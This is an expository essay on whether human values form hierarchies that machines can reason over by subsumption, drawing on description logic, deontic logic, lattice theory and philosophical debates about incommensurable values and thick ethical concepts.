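# Whether human values form a hierarchy that machines can reason over by subsumption

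## What a hierarchy of values could mean

A hierarchy of values is an arrangement of value terms, such as privacy, kindness or autonomy, in which some terms stand above others. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have drawn up many of them. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have had formal languages in which a program can work out what follows from an arrangement of terms. The basic inference is subsumption, which means that whatever falls under a specific term also falls under the more general terms above it. Every mother is a parent, so if Julia is a mother, she is a parent. A program could apply the same inference to values and conclude that whoever does something kind does something good, and that whoever keeps data confidential protects privacy. Whether these inferences are safe depends on what puts one value above another.

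Suppose a firm promises its customers not to sell their data, then sells the data to a broker in encrypted form and reports that it "protects privacy". Encryption does protect privacy in some sense, so the report may well be true. But the firm has broken its promise, whether or not the broker has the key, because selling encrypted data is still selling data. The firm has replaced a specific commitment with the general value behind it, then served that value in another way. Encrypting data and refusing to sell it are sibling terms because both fall under protecting privacy, at least as the firm uses the words, and neither falls under the other. A human auditor or a program that checks conduct against general values could therefore repeat the firm's misleading report without making a logical error.

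### Four relations with one name

Someone who places "refusing to sell data" below "privacy" could mean that refusing is a kind of privacy protection, that it matters less than privacy, that it is a means to privacy, or that it is what privacy requires of a particular firm. People call all four arrangements hierarchies, but each supports different inferences.

Only the relation "is a kind of" supports subsumption. If refusing to sell is a kind of privacy protection, then every refusal to sell protects privacy. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that the language model Claude expresses in real conversations, sorts 3,307 AI values into a multilevel taxonomy by something close to this relation. The match is inexact because the taxonomy comes from clustering, which can group two terms that resemble each other even though some instances of the narrower term fall outside the broader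 one. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values also relies partly on this relation, since it assumes that most concrete values fall under ten broad ones. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) notes this assumption and criticizes most AI research on values for representing them with nothing richer than a preference ordering.

A preference ordering ranks values by priority. Schwartz (2022) holds that people rank their values by importance, and that the resulting system of priorities characterises them as individuals. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) uses "hierarchy" in this sense when it compares average importance ratings for ten types of value across nations. A ranking can help resolve conflicts between values. If a person puts security above hedonism, then security should usually win when the two conflict, but it doesn't follow that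 hedonism is a kind of security. The ranking may have gaps if some values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In the firm's case, ranking privacy above revenue would imply that the sale was a bad choice, but it would not help anyone decide what counts as a sale.

Means and ends form another kind of hierarchy. In the standard division, given in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people value ends for their own sakes and means for the sake of the ends they promote. Valuing an end gives people a reason to pursue the means, but that reason lapses if the means stops working or the end is already secure. Achieving the means does not guarantee the end, since a firm can encrypt its files and then have the key stolen. *Conflict Transformation and Management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* (2023) builds such hierarchies from graphs in which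 arrows stand for influence between values. It proves that if a graph has only one "fundamental" value, a directed path leads to it from every other value. But the definition allows arrows to stand for negative as well as positive influence, so a path to the fundamental value does not show that pursuing the lower value promotes it.

Engineers have a different problem, which is that "privacy" is too general to build anything from. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a "values hierarchy" with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Going down, designers specify what the value demands in a particular context. Going up, they ask for the sake of what they are pursuing a requirement. Neither direction is a deduction, as the firm's case shows. Van de Poel finds at least three conceptions of informational privacy in the moral and legal literature:

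- If privacy is secrecy, selling data that the broker cannot read may leave it intact.
- If privacy is people's control over who receives their information, the firm violated it, since no customer agreed to a sale.
- If privacy is contextual integrity, meaning that information should flow only as the norms of its original setting allow, the verdict turns on what customers of such a firm can reasonably expect. A sale to a broker probably fails.

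So a specification supports only a conditional conclusion: given this conception and this context, meeting the requirement counts as respecting the value.

Published hierarchies often mix these relations. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on everyday dilemmas, arranges 158 value concepts on four levels and draws on Maslow, Rokeach, Scheler and Schwartz. Maslow ordered needs by urgency, Rokeach separated ends from means, and Scheler ranked values as higher and lower. The benchmark places health under "survival security", which looks like a kind-of relation, but its three top categories run from material foundations to spiritual aspirations, which looks like a ranking. A program that treated every link in such a hierarchy as subsumption would draw some sound conclusions and some absurd ones, and nothing in the hierarchy would distinguish them.

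### Preorders, partial orders and lattices

In mathematics, a preorder is a relation that is reflexive (every term is related to itself) and transitive (if A is below B and B is below C, then A is below C). "Is a kind of" is a preorder if every term counts as a kind of itself. In a preorder, two different terms can each be below the other, such as "client data" and "customer data" when a firm uses them in different policies to mean the same thing. A partial order rules this out by adding antisymmetry, which means that if A is below B and B is below A, they are the same term. In practice, merging synonyms turns a preorder into a partial order. A partial order can still contain many pairs in which neither term is below the other.

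Here are five terms that the firm might use, with each line running up from a narrower term to a broader one:

```
                     guarding information
                        /             \
     protecting privacy             protecting trade secrets
              |       \                 /       |
              |             \     /             |
              |                X                |
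              |             /     \             |
              |       /                 \       |
  encrypting customer data       refusing to sell customer data
```

The lower two terms fall under both of the middle ones because a customer list is private information and is also worth money to the firm's rivals. Neither middle term falls under the other, since letting customers delete their records protects privacy but no trade secret, while locking up a recipe protects a trade secret but nobody's privacy.

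A lattice is a partial order in which every two terms have a join and a meet. The join, or least upper bound, is a term above both that lies below every other term above both. The meet, or greatest lower bound, is defined the same way in the other direction. The five terms do not form a lattice, because encrypting and refusing to sell have neither a join nor a meet. Three terms lie above both, but none is the least, since neither privacy nor trade secrets lies below the other. No term in the diagram lies below both encrypting and refusing to sell.

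None of these definitions mentions kinds or values. *Denotational Semantics for ODRL* (Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a standard language for digital licences, uses a single ordering symbol both for purposes, where one is a kind of another, and for places, where one is part of another. France is below Europe in this ordering, although it is not a kind of Europe. Proving that human values are partially ordered would therefore not show which relation orders them.

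### Subsumption as set inclusion

Description logics are formal languages for defining concepts, in which a program can compute which concepts subsume which. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) explains how they work. An interpretation specifies a domain of individuals and assigns each concept a subset of that domain. The statement C ⊑ D, read as "D subsumes C", holds in an interpretation when every individual in the set for C is also in the set for D. An ontology is a list of such statements, called axioms, and a conclusion follows from the ontology if it holds in every interpretation that makes all the axioms true.

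For the firm, let the individuals be the things it does with customer data, and let *deal* name its transaction with the broker. Four axioms describe the case:

1. EncryptedSale ≡ Sale ⊓ Encrypted. An encrypted sale is anything that is both a sale and encrypted. The sign ⊓ stands for the intersection of two sets.
2. Sale ⊑ Breach. Any sale of customer data breaks the promise.
3. Encrypted ⊑ ProtectsPrivacy. This is the firm's own view of encryption.
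4. EncryptedSale(*deal*). The transaction was an encrypted sale.

Axiom 4 puts the deal in EncryptedSale. That set is the overlap of Sale and Encrypted (axiom 1), so the deal belongs to both. Axiom 2 then puts it in Breach because it is in Sale, and axiom 3 puts it in ProtectsPrivacy because it is in Encrypted. The program returns both conclusions, which do not contradict each other, but the firm reported only one of them.

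A customer who reads only the report knows that the firm's conduct protected privacy, and perhaps also that refusing to sell is one way of protecting privacy (Refusal ⊑ ProtectsPrivacy). They cannot conclude that the firm refused to sell, because nothing they know implies the reverse inclusion. Everything they know is consistent with an interpretation in which the deal lies inside ProtectsPrivacy and Refusal is empty. The customer also cannot infer that there were no sales just because the report doesn't mention any. Description logics make an open-world assumption, under which a fact that the axioms leave unsettled stays open instead of counting as false.

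The firm and its customers disagree about axiom 3, and logic is of limited help in settling the dispute. Krötzsch and colleagues point out that a name in an ontology is an identifier with no intrinsic meaning. The program's only information about ProtectsPrivacy comes from the axioms, and it would draw the same inferences if the label were "Banana". A customer advocate might add a fifth axiom, that no sale protects privacy (Sale ⊓ ProtectsPrivacy ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the empty concept). No interpretation satisfies all five axioms, and every statement follows from an inconsistent ontology. Software can detect the inconsistency, but people need a view about privacy to decide which axiom to delete.

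People writing axioms can also mistake them for constraints, which Krötzsch and colleagues describe as a very common source of modelling errors. A compliance officer might write axiom 3 as a requirement that encrypted transfers protect privacy. In a database, a constraint to that effect would reject an encrypted transfer that nobody had recorded as protecting privacy. A description-logic program would instead infer from the encryption alone that the transfer protects privacy, so the axiom would not test whether the officer's requirement was met.

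### Why almost anything can be a lattice

Finding that human values form a lattice would not be an important discovery, because any language that can combine concepts with "and" and "or" produces a lattice once synonyms are merged. The intersection C ⊓ D is the largest set inside both C and D, so it is their meet. The union C ⊔ D is the smallest set that contains both, so it is their join. For example, "privacy or punctuality" is the join of privacy and punctuality, even if nobody has ever cared about it under that description.

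Even a vocabulary without "and" and "or" fits inside a lattice. Holbrook MacNeille showed in 1937 that every partial order embeds in a complete lattice, in which every set of terms, not just every pair, has a join and a meet. The embedding preserves the order among the original terms exactly. The smallest such lattice is the Dedekind–MacNeille completion, which generalises Richard Dedekind's construction of the real numbers from the rationals. Its nodes are the distinct sets produced by starting with any set of terms, collecting every term at or above all of them, and then collecting every term at or below all of those.

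Applied to the diagram above, the procedure keeps the original five terms and adds two nodes. One is a bottom element beneath all the others. The other lies above encrypting and refusing to sell and below privacy and trade secrets, and supplies the missing join. This second node could equally be read as "encrypting or refusing to sell" or as "protecting both privacy and trade secrets". These are different concepts, since locking the filing cabinet that holds the customer records satisfies the second but not the first. The completion has a single node for both because it is built only from the order among the five terms.

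The theorem applies even when the terms are unrelated. If we assume no relations between privacy, kindness and punctuality, the completion still produces a lattice by adding a top and a bottom. With larger vocabularies, the completion can be exponentially bigger than the original order, so most of its nodes may be terms that nobody ever used. The substantive questions are which subsumptions hold between the original terms, and whether an added node corresponds to anything that someone values or could promise.

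### What passes up and what passes down

Even when a subsumption is correct, the inferences it supports depend on the kind of statement. An event that falls under the narrower category also falls under the broader one, so a firm that sold encrypted data sold data. Promises, permissions and bans, which are not facts about what happened, follow the rules of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

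The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents the best-known system, Standard Deontic Logic. In this system, if *p* logically implies *q*, then an obligation that *p* implies an obligation that *q*. This follows because "if *p* then *q*" is then a logical truth, and the system treats every logical truth as obligatory. By one of the system's axioms, if a conditional and its first half are both obligatory, so is its second half. Specific obligations therefore imply more general ones, so a duty to encrypt data with a long key implies a duty to encrypt the data. The rule applies only where *p* logically implies *q*, so a program that applies it to "encryption protects privacy" treats a contested judgement as a logical truth.

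Prohibitions pass in the opposite direction, from the general to the specific, by the same rule. Forbidding an act means making it obligatory not to do it. Selling encrypted data implies selling data, so not selling data implies not selling encrypted data. An obligation not to sell data therefore entails an obligation not to sell encrypted data.

Permission is more complicated because it has a weak and a strong sense. Standard Deontic Logic uses the weak sense, in which whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Weak permission passes upwards: if one sale is permissible, then not all selling is forbidden. But people who grant permission usually mean something stronger. "You may work or relax" normally leaves the choice to the listener, so permission for the general thing covers each specific way of doing it. Governatori and Rotolo (2019) show in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical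 Deontic Logic?* that accepting both the upward rule and this free-choice rule turns any permission into permission for everything. For example, if a firm may encrypt the data, the upward rule implies that it may encrypt the data or sell it, and the free-choice rule then implies that it may sell it.

Their remedy is to separate weak permission from strong permission. A strong permission exists only where a norm explicitly grants it. They drop the upward rule for strong permissions and let these pass down only to options that nothing forbids. Even ordinary cases need this restriction. For example, etiquette allows dinner guests to eat or to talk but forbids talking while eating, so the general permission to talk does not cover a guest with a full mouth.

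The table gives the direction in which each status standardly passes, reading permission in the strong sense.

| Status | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Specific to general | The firm sold encrypted customer data, so it sold customer data. |
| Obligation | Specific to general | The firm must encrypt the data with a long key, so it must encrypt the data. |
| Permission | General to specific | The firm may analyse the data, so it may compute averages from it, unless something forbids that. |
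| Prohibition | General to specific | The firm must not sell customer data, so it must not sell it in encrypted form. |

Software already relies on the permission row. In *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking*, Bonatti, Kirrane and colleagues (2020) count data processing as compliant when it is a subclass of what the person consented to. The obligation row is harder to defend because it implies that anyone with a duty to post a letter also has a duty to post it or burn it, a result known as Ross's paradox. Later cases test all four rows.

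The rows also show how the firm's report can look like evidence that it kept its promise when it didn't. The promise is a prohibition on selling data, so it reaches down to sales of encrypted data, and the firm broke it by making such sales. But the promise can also be described as an obligation to refrain from selling. If refraining is a kind of protecting privacy, that obligation passes up, and the firm has a duty to protect privacy. The fact that it encrypted the data also passes up, so the firm did protect privacy and seems to have done its duty. Each step is valid if one accepts the firm's view that encrypting data protects privacy. But the result is not evidence that the firm kept its promise, because a firm can fulfill the general duty that follows from a promise without doing what it promised.

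## Choosing between two careers when neither is better

Someone can know that two options serve the same value without knowing which is better. Encrypting customer data and refusing to sell it may both protect privacy, but a firm that can afford only one still has to choose. The betterness order ranks options by how good they are, and many philosophers think it has gaps.

Their standard example comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells it, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would then beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. With a pay rise as the improvement, it runs:

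1. Law is not better than music, and music is not better than law.
2. Law with a small pay rise is better than law without it.
3. Law with the pay rise is not better than music.
4. So law and music are not equally good.

Premise 2 is hard to deny if nothing else about the job changes. The conclusion follows because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If two suitcases weigh the same, putting a coin in one makes it heavier. Likewise, if law and music were equally good, the career with the pay rise would be better than the other, but according to premise 3, it isn't. The controversy is about premises 1 and 3, since someone who simply couldn't tell which career was better might find both plausible.

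Raz turned the pattern into a test. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than only one of them.

### Value pluralism

Value pluralism is the view that there are many values that do not reduce to one. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the modern debate to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", where he suggested that conflicts between kinds of liberty might be clashes between absolute and incommensurable values. Raz's test applies to options, not values, and pluralism does not imply that any options pass it.

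A pluralist can easily rank two jobs if one is both better paid and more interesting. A pluralist could even rank every pair of options if some values trumped others, which is James Griffin's term for any amount of one value outweighing any amount of another. If security trumped self-expression, for example, people could rank careers by security and use self-expression to break ties. Conversely, Chang points out that even a single value might leave gaps in the ranking if it varies in quality as well as quantity, as John Stuart Mill thought pleasure does.

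Whether two options are comparable also depends on the respect in which someone compares them, which Chang calls the covering consideration. A career in law may clearly offer more financial stability than one in music, even if neither is better overall.

### Two careers scored on two values

Suppose that law scores 8 out of 10 for security and 3 for self-expression, and that music scores 3 and 8. One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on at least one, so neither career dominates the other. A pay rise that lifts law's security score to 9 makes it dominate the original legal career but not music, so law and music pass Raz's test under this ranking.

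"Scores at least as high on both values" is a partial order on pairs of scores. It is also a lattice. The meet of two pairs takes the lower score on each value, and the join takes the higher:

```
                (8,8)
               /     \
      law (8,3)       music (3,8)
               \     /
                (3,3)
```

The join does not rank law against music. It also does not give the person a third option, because the join, (8,8), describes a career as secure as law and as expressive as music, and such a career may not be available.

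Dominance leaves more gaps than betterness plausibly does. It fails to rank (9,3) above (2,4), although few people would hesitate between those jobs. To rank them, a person needs some view of how the values trade off. Suppose that reasonable people give security a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and give the rest to self-expression. The weighted totals are then:

| Weight on security | Law (8,3) | Law with pay rise (9,3) | Music (3,8) |
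|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

If "better" means better at every reasonable weight, all three premises of the small improvement argument are true. The pay rise always improves law, but music beats both legal careers when security has a weight of 0.4 and loses to both at 0.6. The model works only if numbers can measure security and self-expression, which some believers in incomparability would deny. It still helps distinguish the rival accounts, which explain the conflicting rankings differently.

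### Incomparability, parity and rough equality

Raz holds that law and music are incomparable, meaning that only negative comparisons, such as "not better", hold between them. To support the general idea, he points out that most people would be indignant if offered money to leave their spouse for a month. In his view, believing that companionship and money are incommensurable is part of what qualifies a person to have such a relationship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because anyone who took the money would then be acting against reason.

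Chang replies that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The case also does little to support the career example, because nobody is indignant when a careers adviser compares law with music.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued that nothing of value is incomparable and that there are more ways of comparing things than philosophers had supposed. In her later "chaining argument", she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that when two things differ greatly in kind, a small change in one respect cannot make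 a comparable pair incomparable. She applies this principle to each sculptor in turn, back up the line, and infers that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Since Michelangelo is not more creative than Mozart, less creative or equally creative, Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par".

Critics suspect that this argument is a sorites, the kind that "proves" there are no heaps because removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. The scores show how the principle about small changes could fail. Under dominance, a career at (4,3) is unranked against music, while one at (3,3) is worse. Using the range of weights moves this boundary to a security score of about 6.3 but doesn't remove it. Chang could reply that real values have no sharp boundaries, but neither do heaps, and the argument about heaps is still unsound.

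The difference between parity and incomparability matters to Chang because she thinks only a positive comparison can justify a choice. On her view, a person can justifiably choose either law or music if the two are on a par, but neither if they are incomparable. The economist Amartya Sen requires only that no alternative be better than the one chosen. By that standard, the person can justifiably choose either career in both cases.

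Griffin and Derek Parfit proposed that such options are "roughly equal". In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, yet the novelist may be neither better nor worse than either poet. Parfit thought some comparisons are inherently imprecise. He denied that the imprecision was vagueness or ignorance, and called it "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

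It is hard to say what rough equality adds. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) notes that rough equality is defined using a third item, whereas "better" and "equally good" relate two. Chang interprets rough equality as one thing being better than another by no measurable amount. If that is right, one of the two careers is better, and premise 1 is false.

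### Vagueness

John Broome thinks no fourth relation is needed, because "better" is vague. He uses an account of vagueness on which a vague word has many admissible precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a sentence is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. If each weight in the table is a sharpening, it is indefinite whether law is better than music, but definitely true that one is at least as good as the other. Premises 1 and 3 then seem true only because we easily confuse "not definitely better" with "definitely not better".

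In 1997 Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relied on what he called the collapsing principle: if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. His reasoning is that *x* then has an advantage over *y*, and any advantage should be enough to make it better.

Suppose legal careers range from dreadful to superb, and those in a middle zone are definitely neither better nor worse than a career in music, nor equally good. The zone presumably has a blurred upper edge, where legal careers are definitely not worse than music and are borderline cases of being better. By the collapsing principle, these careers are better, so they are not borderline cases. The edge therefore cannot be blurred, and if betterness is always vague at its edges, there is no such zone.

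The principle has counterexamples. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) describes a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Partway through, it is indefinite whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue's original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than its original bronze. The analogous principle for "heavier" therefore implies that the statue is heavier, but that would settle that at least some of the crown is already part of it.

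Luke Elson's counterexample is a traveller whose only preference is for large countries over all others. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. The collapsing principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, which requires France to be definitely not large.

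In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome accepts Elson's counterexample and now relies more on a puzzle about sequences of choices. Suppose, in the careers case, that someone turns down law with the pay rise to play music, then the next day gives up music for law without the pay rise. They end up with a worse job than they could have had, although neither choice looked like a mistake. If the careers are definitely incommensurable, both choices were permissible. If "better" is vague, every sharpening makes at least one of them wrong. At any weight on security above 5/11, law with the pay rise was better than music, so the first choice was wrong. At any weight below 1/2, music was better than law without the pay rise, so the second was wrong. Every weight falls into at least one of these ranges.

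This is an advantage of Broome's account only for those who think the person must have gone wrong somewhere. Broome once held that they might have done nothing wrong, and simply lost something by changing their mind. Chang has a different objection. People can settle a vague case of baldness by stipulating what "bald" means, but someone torn between two careers cannot settle which to pursue by stipulating what "better" means. Chang grants that vagueness might lie in the world instead of in language, but thinks hard choices are not vague in that way either.

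### Complete comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue that if two things can be assessed for how good they are, then one is at least as good as the other. They defend the same principle for every comparative in natural language, including "taller" and "funnier". They argue partly from ordinary inferences such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better", which sounds valid. If the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false.

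Another argument uses a principle called Strong Monotonicity, which implies that a good career is better than one that isn't good. If a bad legal career is improved by ten dollars at a time until it is good, there must be a step at which it becomes good. If small improvements never settle hard comparisons, there should be a musical career that is incomparable with the legal careers just before and just after that step. But if the musical career is good, it is better than the legal career just before the step, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the one just after. So it can't be incomparable with both.

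Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity in *In defense of value incomparability*. One way to resist these arguments is to reject the principle, which could fail for the careers scored here. Suppose that a good career must total at least 5.2 at every reasonable weight. Law with the pay rise is then good, since it never falls below 5.4, but music isn't, since it falls to 5.0. Yet music scores higher than law with the pay rise when security has a weight of 0.4, so the good career is not better at every weight. Anyone who rejects the principle still has to explain why "Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, so Kara is healthier" sounds obviously right.

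Dorr and colleagues suggest that apparent gaps are borderline cases of vague words. This leads them to much the same view of the careers as Broome, but without the collapsing principle. Their view also fits the experience of a hard choice, since it can be true that one career is at least as good as the other even if nobody can say which.

### Required and permissible preferences

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, one option is better than another if rationality requires preferring it. Two options are equally good if rationality requires indifference, and on a par if it permits preferring either. In the model, each weight represents a permissible set of preferences. A person may prefer law or music, but must prefer law with the pay rise to law without it.

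This fits the career example well because two sensible people with the same information might choose differently. It also makes parity less mysterious as a fourth relation, since it consists of two permissions. Rabinowicz combines requirements and permissions with preference, indifference and the absence of either, and finds 15 logically possible relations, though some may have no real instances.

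Dorr and colleagues object that Rabinowicz's analysis breaks the usual link between "better" and "at least as good". Suppose that the permissible weights on security run only from 0.5 to 0.6, and that law ties with music at 0.5 and wins at every other permissible weight. A rational person must then either prefer law or be indifferent, so law is at least as good as music, but music is not at least as good as law. Normally it would follow that law is better. On Rabinowicz's analysis law is not better, because a rational person doesn't have to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result.

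### Turning several orders into one score

Engineers often close the gaps to get a usable ranking. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, represent each value as a weak order over options, a ranking that allows ties but no gaps. They score each option on each value, then combine the scores in a weighted sum. Any two sums can be compared, so every option is ranked against every other. They acknowledge that human preferences may be incomplete because of incommensurable values, but their format for recording preferences allows only a preference for one option, a preference for the other, or indifference.

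They tested the system on 3,492 choices between pairs of train routes by 388 people in Switzerland, using time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort as the values. They counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. This dominance order left 28% of the comparisons unsettled, and they allowed the model to settle those in any way. When they fitted one set of weights to everybody, the model put almost all the weight on comfort and matched about 81% of people's choices. They suspect that the model got this result by settling the open comparisons in whatever way best fitted the choices. If so, the heavy weight on "comfort" is poor evidence that passengers cared mostly about comfort.

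A weighted sum also needs the options' scores on each value, because their order on each value is not enough to determine the overall ranking. In an example from the paper's supplement, three options score (1,0), (0,1) and (0.3,0.3) on two values. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which matches a person's ranking of them. Changing the third option's scores to (0.3,0.7) leaves the order on each value unchanged, but no weights can then reproduce the person's ranking, because whenever the first option beats the second, the third beats the second too.

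A system that ranks options by a weighted sum cannot reproduce the pattern in Raz's example. If law and music receive the same total, the system treats them as equally good, and a pay rise worth one point makes it rank law higher. A weighted sum may still be a sensible way to recommend a train.

### Why gaps in betterness do not affect subsumption

A betterness order with gaps can still be a partial order, since the definition allows unranked pairs, provided we merge equally good options as we merge synonyms in a concept hierarchy. But this order ranks options, whereas subsumption relates concepts. Career subsumes LegalCareer because every legal career is a career, whether law is better than music, on a par with it or incomparable with it. Even ranking every career from best to worst would not make LegalCareer subsume MusicalCareer.

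Even if Dorr and colleagues are entirely right, the ordering of concepts would still have gaps. They note that logicians sometimes say "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and that in many pairs of propositions neither entails the other. They do not count this as a counterexample because they think this phrase is not a genuine comparative. Subsumption is a similar relation between concepts, so their principle gives no reason to expect that one of any two value concepts subsumes the other.

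Betterness does produce subsumption between concepts defined by it. Anything better than law with the pay rise is also better than law without it, so "better than law" subsumes "better than law with the pay rise". This inference requires betterness to be transitive, but not complete. Incompleteness affects only how many such subsumptions there are. If every career had a place in a single ranking, one of "better than law" and "better than music" would always subsume the other. If law and music are incommensurable, neither concept need subsume the other, because law with the pay rise is better than law but not better than music, and a slightly better-paid musical career may be better than music but not better than law.

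## Whether kindness is a kind of goodness

Every legal career is a career, but it is less obvious that every kind act is a good act, because "kind" and "good" differ in more than generality. Calling an act good conveys almost nothing beyond approval, while calling it kind also conveys roughly what happened, that one person did something considerate for another. Philosophers call concepts like kind, cruel and selfish "thick" because they combine evaluation with description, and concepts like good, bad, right and wrong "thin". The labels come from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

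A taxonomy that places kindness under goodness lets a program infer that a kind act was good. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is valid. Some define kindness as goodness plus a description, some think kindness is related to goodness as scarlet is to red, and some deny that either concept entails the other.

### Goodness plus a description

The traditional way to define a species is to name its genus and add a differentia, the feature that separates it from the rest of the genus. For example, a human being is an animal that is rational. If kindness is a species of goodness, then Kind ≡ Good ⊓ D, where D is the set of acts that fit some description. Kind ⊑ Good follows because an intersection is a subset of each set in it.

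The definition is informative only if we can say what D is without using the word "kind". If D is the set of kind acts, the formula reduces to Kind ⊑ Good, which is what we wanted to explain.

Elstein and Hurka (*From Thick to Thin*, 2009) defend definitions of this type, but they concede that the description rarely settles every case. Sometimes it specifies only the general type of property that matters. A just distribution, for example, is good because of some property it has as a distribution, but the concept leaves open whether that property is equality or a match with people's merits. Egalitarians and their opponents can therefore disagree about justice while using the same concept.

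The descriptions of many virtues also contain a second evaluation. On their analysis, courage typically involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they died to preserve Greek civilisation, whereas someone who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Benevolence, the closest of their examples to kindness, involves a desire for another person's good. Wanting a friend to learn an important truth that won't make the friend any happier can be benevolent only if knowledge is good apart from its effects.

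Under these analyses, kindness is still a kind of goodness, but the subsumption is less useful. A program could not infer that an act was good from its own judgment that the act was kind, because it would first have to determine what is good to make that judgment. The inference would give it new information only when somebody else had already called the act "kind".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes an alternative from Brent Kyle, who builds thick concepts from thin ones the way "ready for work" builds on "ready". He suggests that "kind" means roughly "good to someone as an end". But a longer phrase does not always imply the adjective it builds on, since a man who is tall for a jockey may not be tall. If "good to someone" works like that, an act can be good to someone without being good. Kyle would presumably resist this, since he thinks evaluation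 is part of what thick terms mean.

### Red and scarlet

Scarlet is a kind of red, but nobody can define it as red plus some independent feature, because it differs from other reds only in being scarlet. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas think that a thick concept like brutal is related to a thin one like "bad in a way" as red is to coloured. On their view, brutality is a specific way of being bad, and no separate description has to distinguish it from the others. In a description logic, such a concept would have an inclusion but no definition. For example, Scarlet ⊑ Red lets a program infer that a scarlet coat is red, but doesn't let it work out which coats are scarlet.

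The analogy with colour has at least two weak points. An act can be both selfish and brutal, whereas shades of a colour exclude each other, so that nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over. If an engineer copied the structure of colour and made sibling values exclude each other, the program would treat a kind and honest answer as a contradiction. The analogy also leaves unclear whether cruelty would be a determinate of badness or of wrongness.

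Another difficulty is that goodness has no obvious equivalents of hue, saturation and brightness, the dimensions along which shades of red differ. Courage and honesty are both moral and usually positive, and both can give people some reason to act, so they cannot be distinguished along those dimensions. Adding descriptive dimensions would bring back the differentia.

None of this is a problem for subsumption, which allows siblings to overlap and terms to have several parents. Changes in valence (whether an evaluation is positive or negative) are a more serious problem. A scarlet coat is always red, but rudeness may sometimes be neutral or even appropriate, and if so, it isn't always a way of being bad.

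### Thick concepts without a thin parent

Jonathan Dancy, Simon Kirchin and Debbie Roberts hold that thick concepts are evaluative in their own right. On their view, someone who thinks an act brutal has already evaluated it, and concluding that it is therefore bad is a further step. Roberts points out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) that if this is right, we cannot assume that thick concepts are related to thin ones by meaning. Anyone who places kindness under goodness would then need a moral argument for doing so.

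Pekka Väyrynen suggests that words such as "chaste" and "lewd" do not contain an evaluation in their meaning. Instead, speakers usually take the evaluation for granted, and listeners pick it up. The linguistic evidence reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is mixed. Calling an act "cruel and not bad in any way for it" sounds contradictory, which suggests that being cruel entails being bad in some way. But someone can complain that this year's carnival wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be. Väyrynen's view explains the carnival example more easily, although speakers' intuitions about such sentences vary.

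Suppose a taxonomy includes Chaste ⊑ Good. A program using this taxonomy to interpret people's statements would attribute approval of chastity to everyone who described someone as chaste. Many people who reject the sexual morality behind the word still know whom it describes. Kindness has fewer critics, but the program would be making the same sort of assumption if it attributed approval of kindness to everyone who called someone kind.

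### Kindness to a torturer

"Every kind act is good" can mean that every kind act is good overall, or only that it is good in one respect. The overall claim is false. A driving examiner who passes a nervous learner out of pity, knowing that he can't brake safely, does something kind but wrong. This case doesn't refute the weaker claim, since we can say that sparing the learner's feelings was good but the danger to everyone else mattered more. Similarly, in W. D. Ross's 1930 theory of duty, considerations such as gratitude always count in favour of an act, although something else may count for more.

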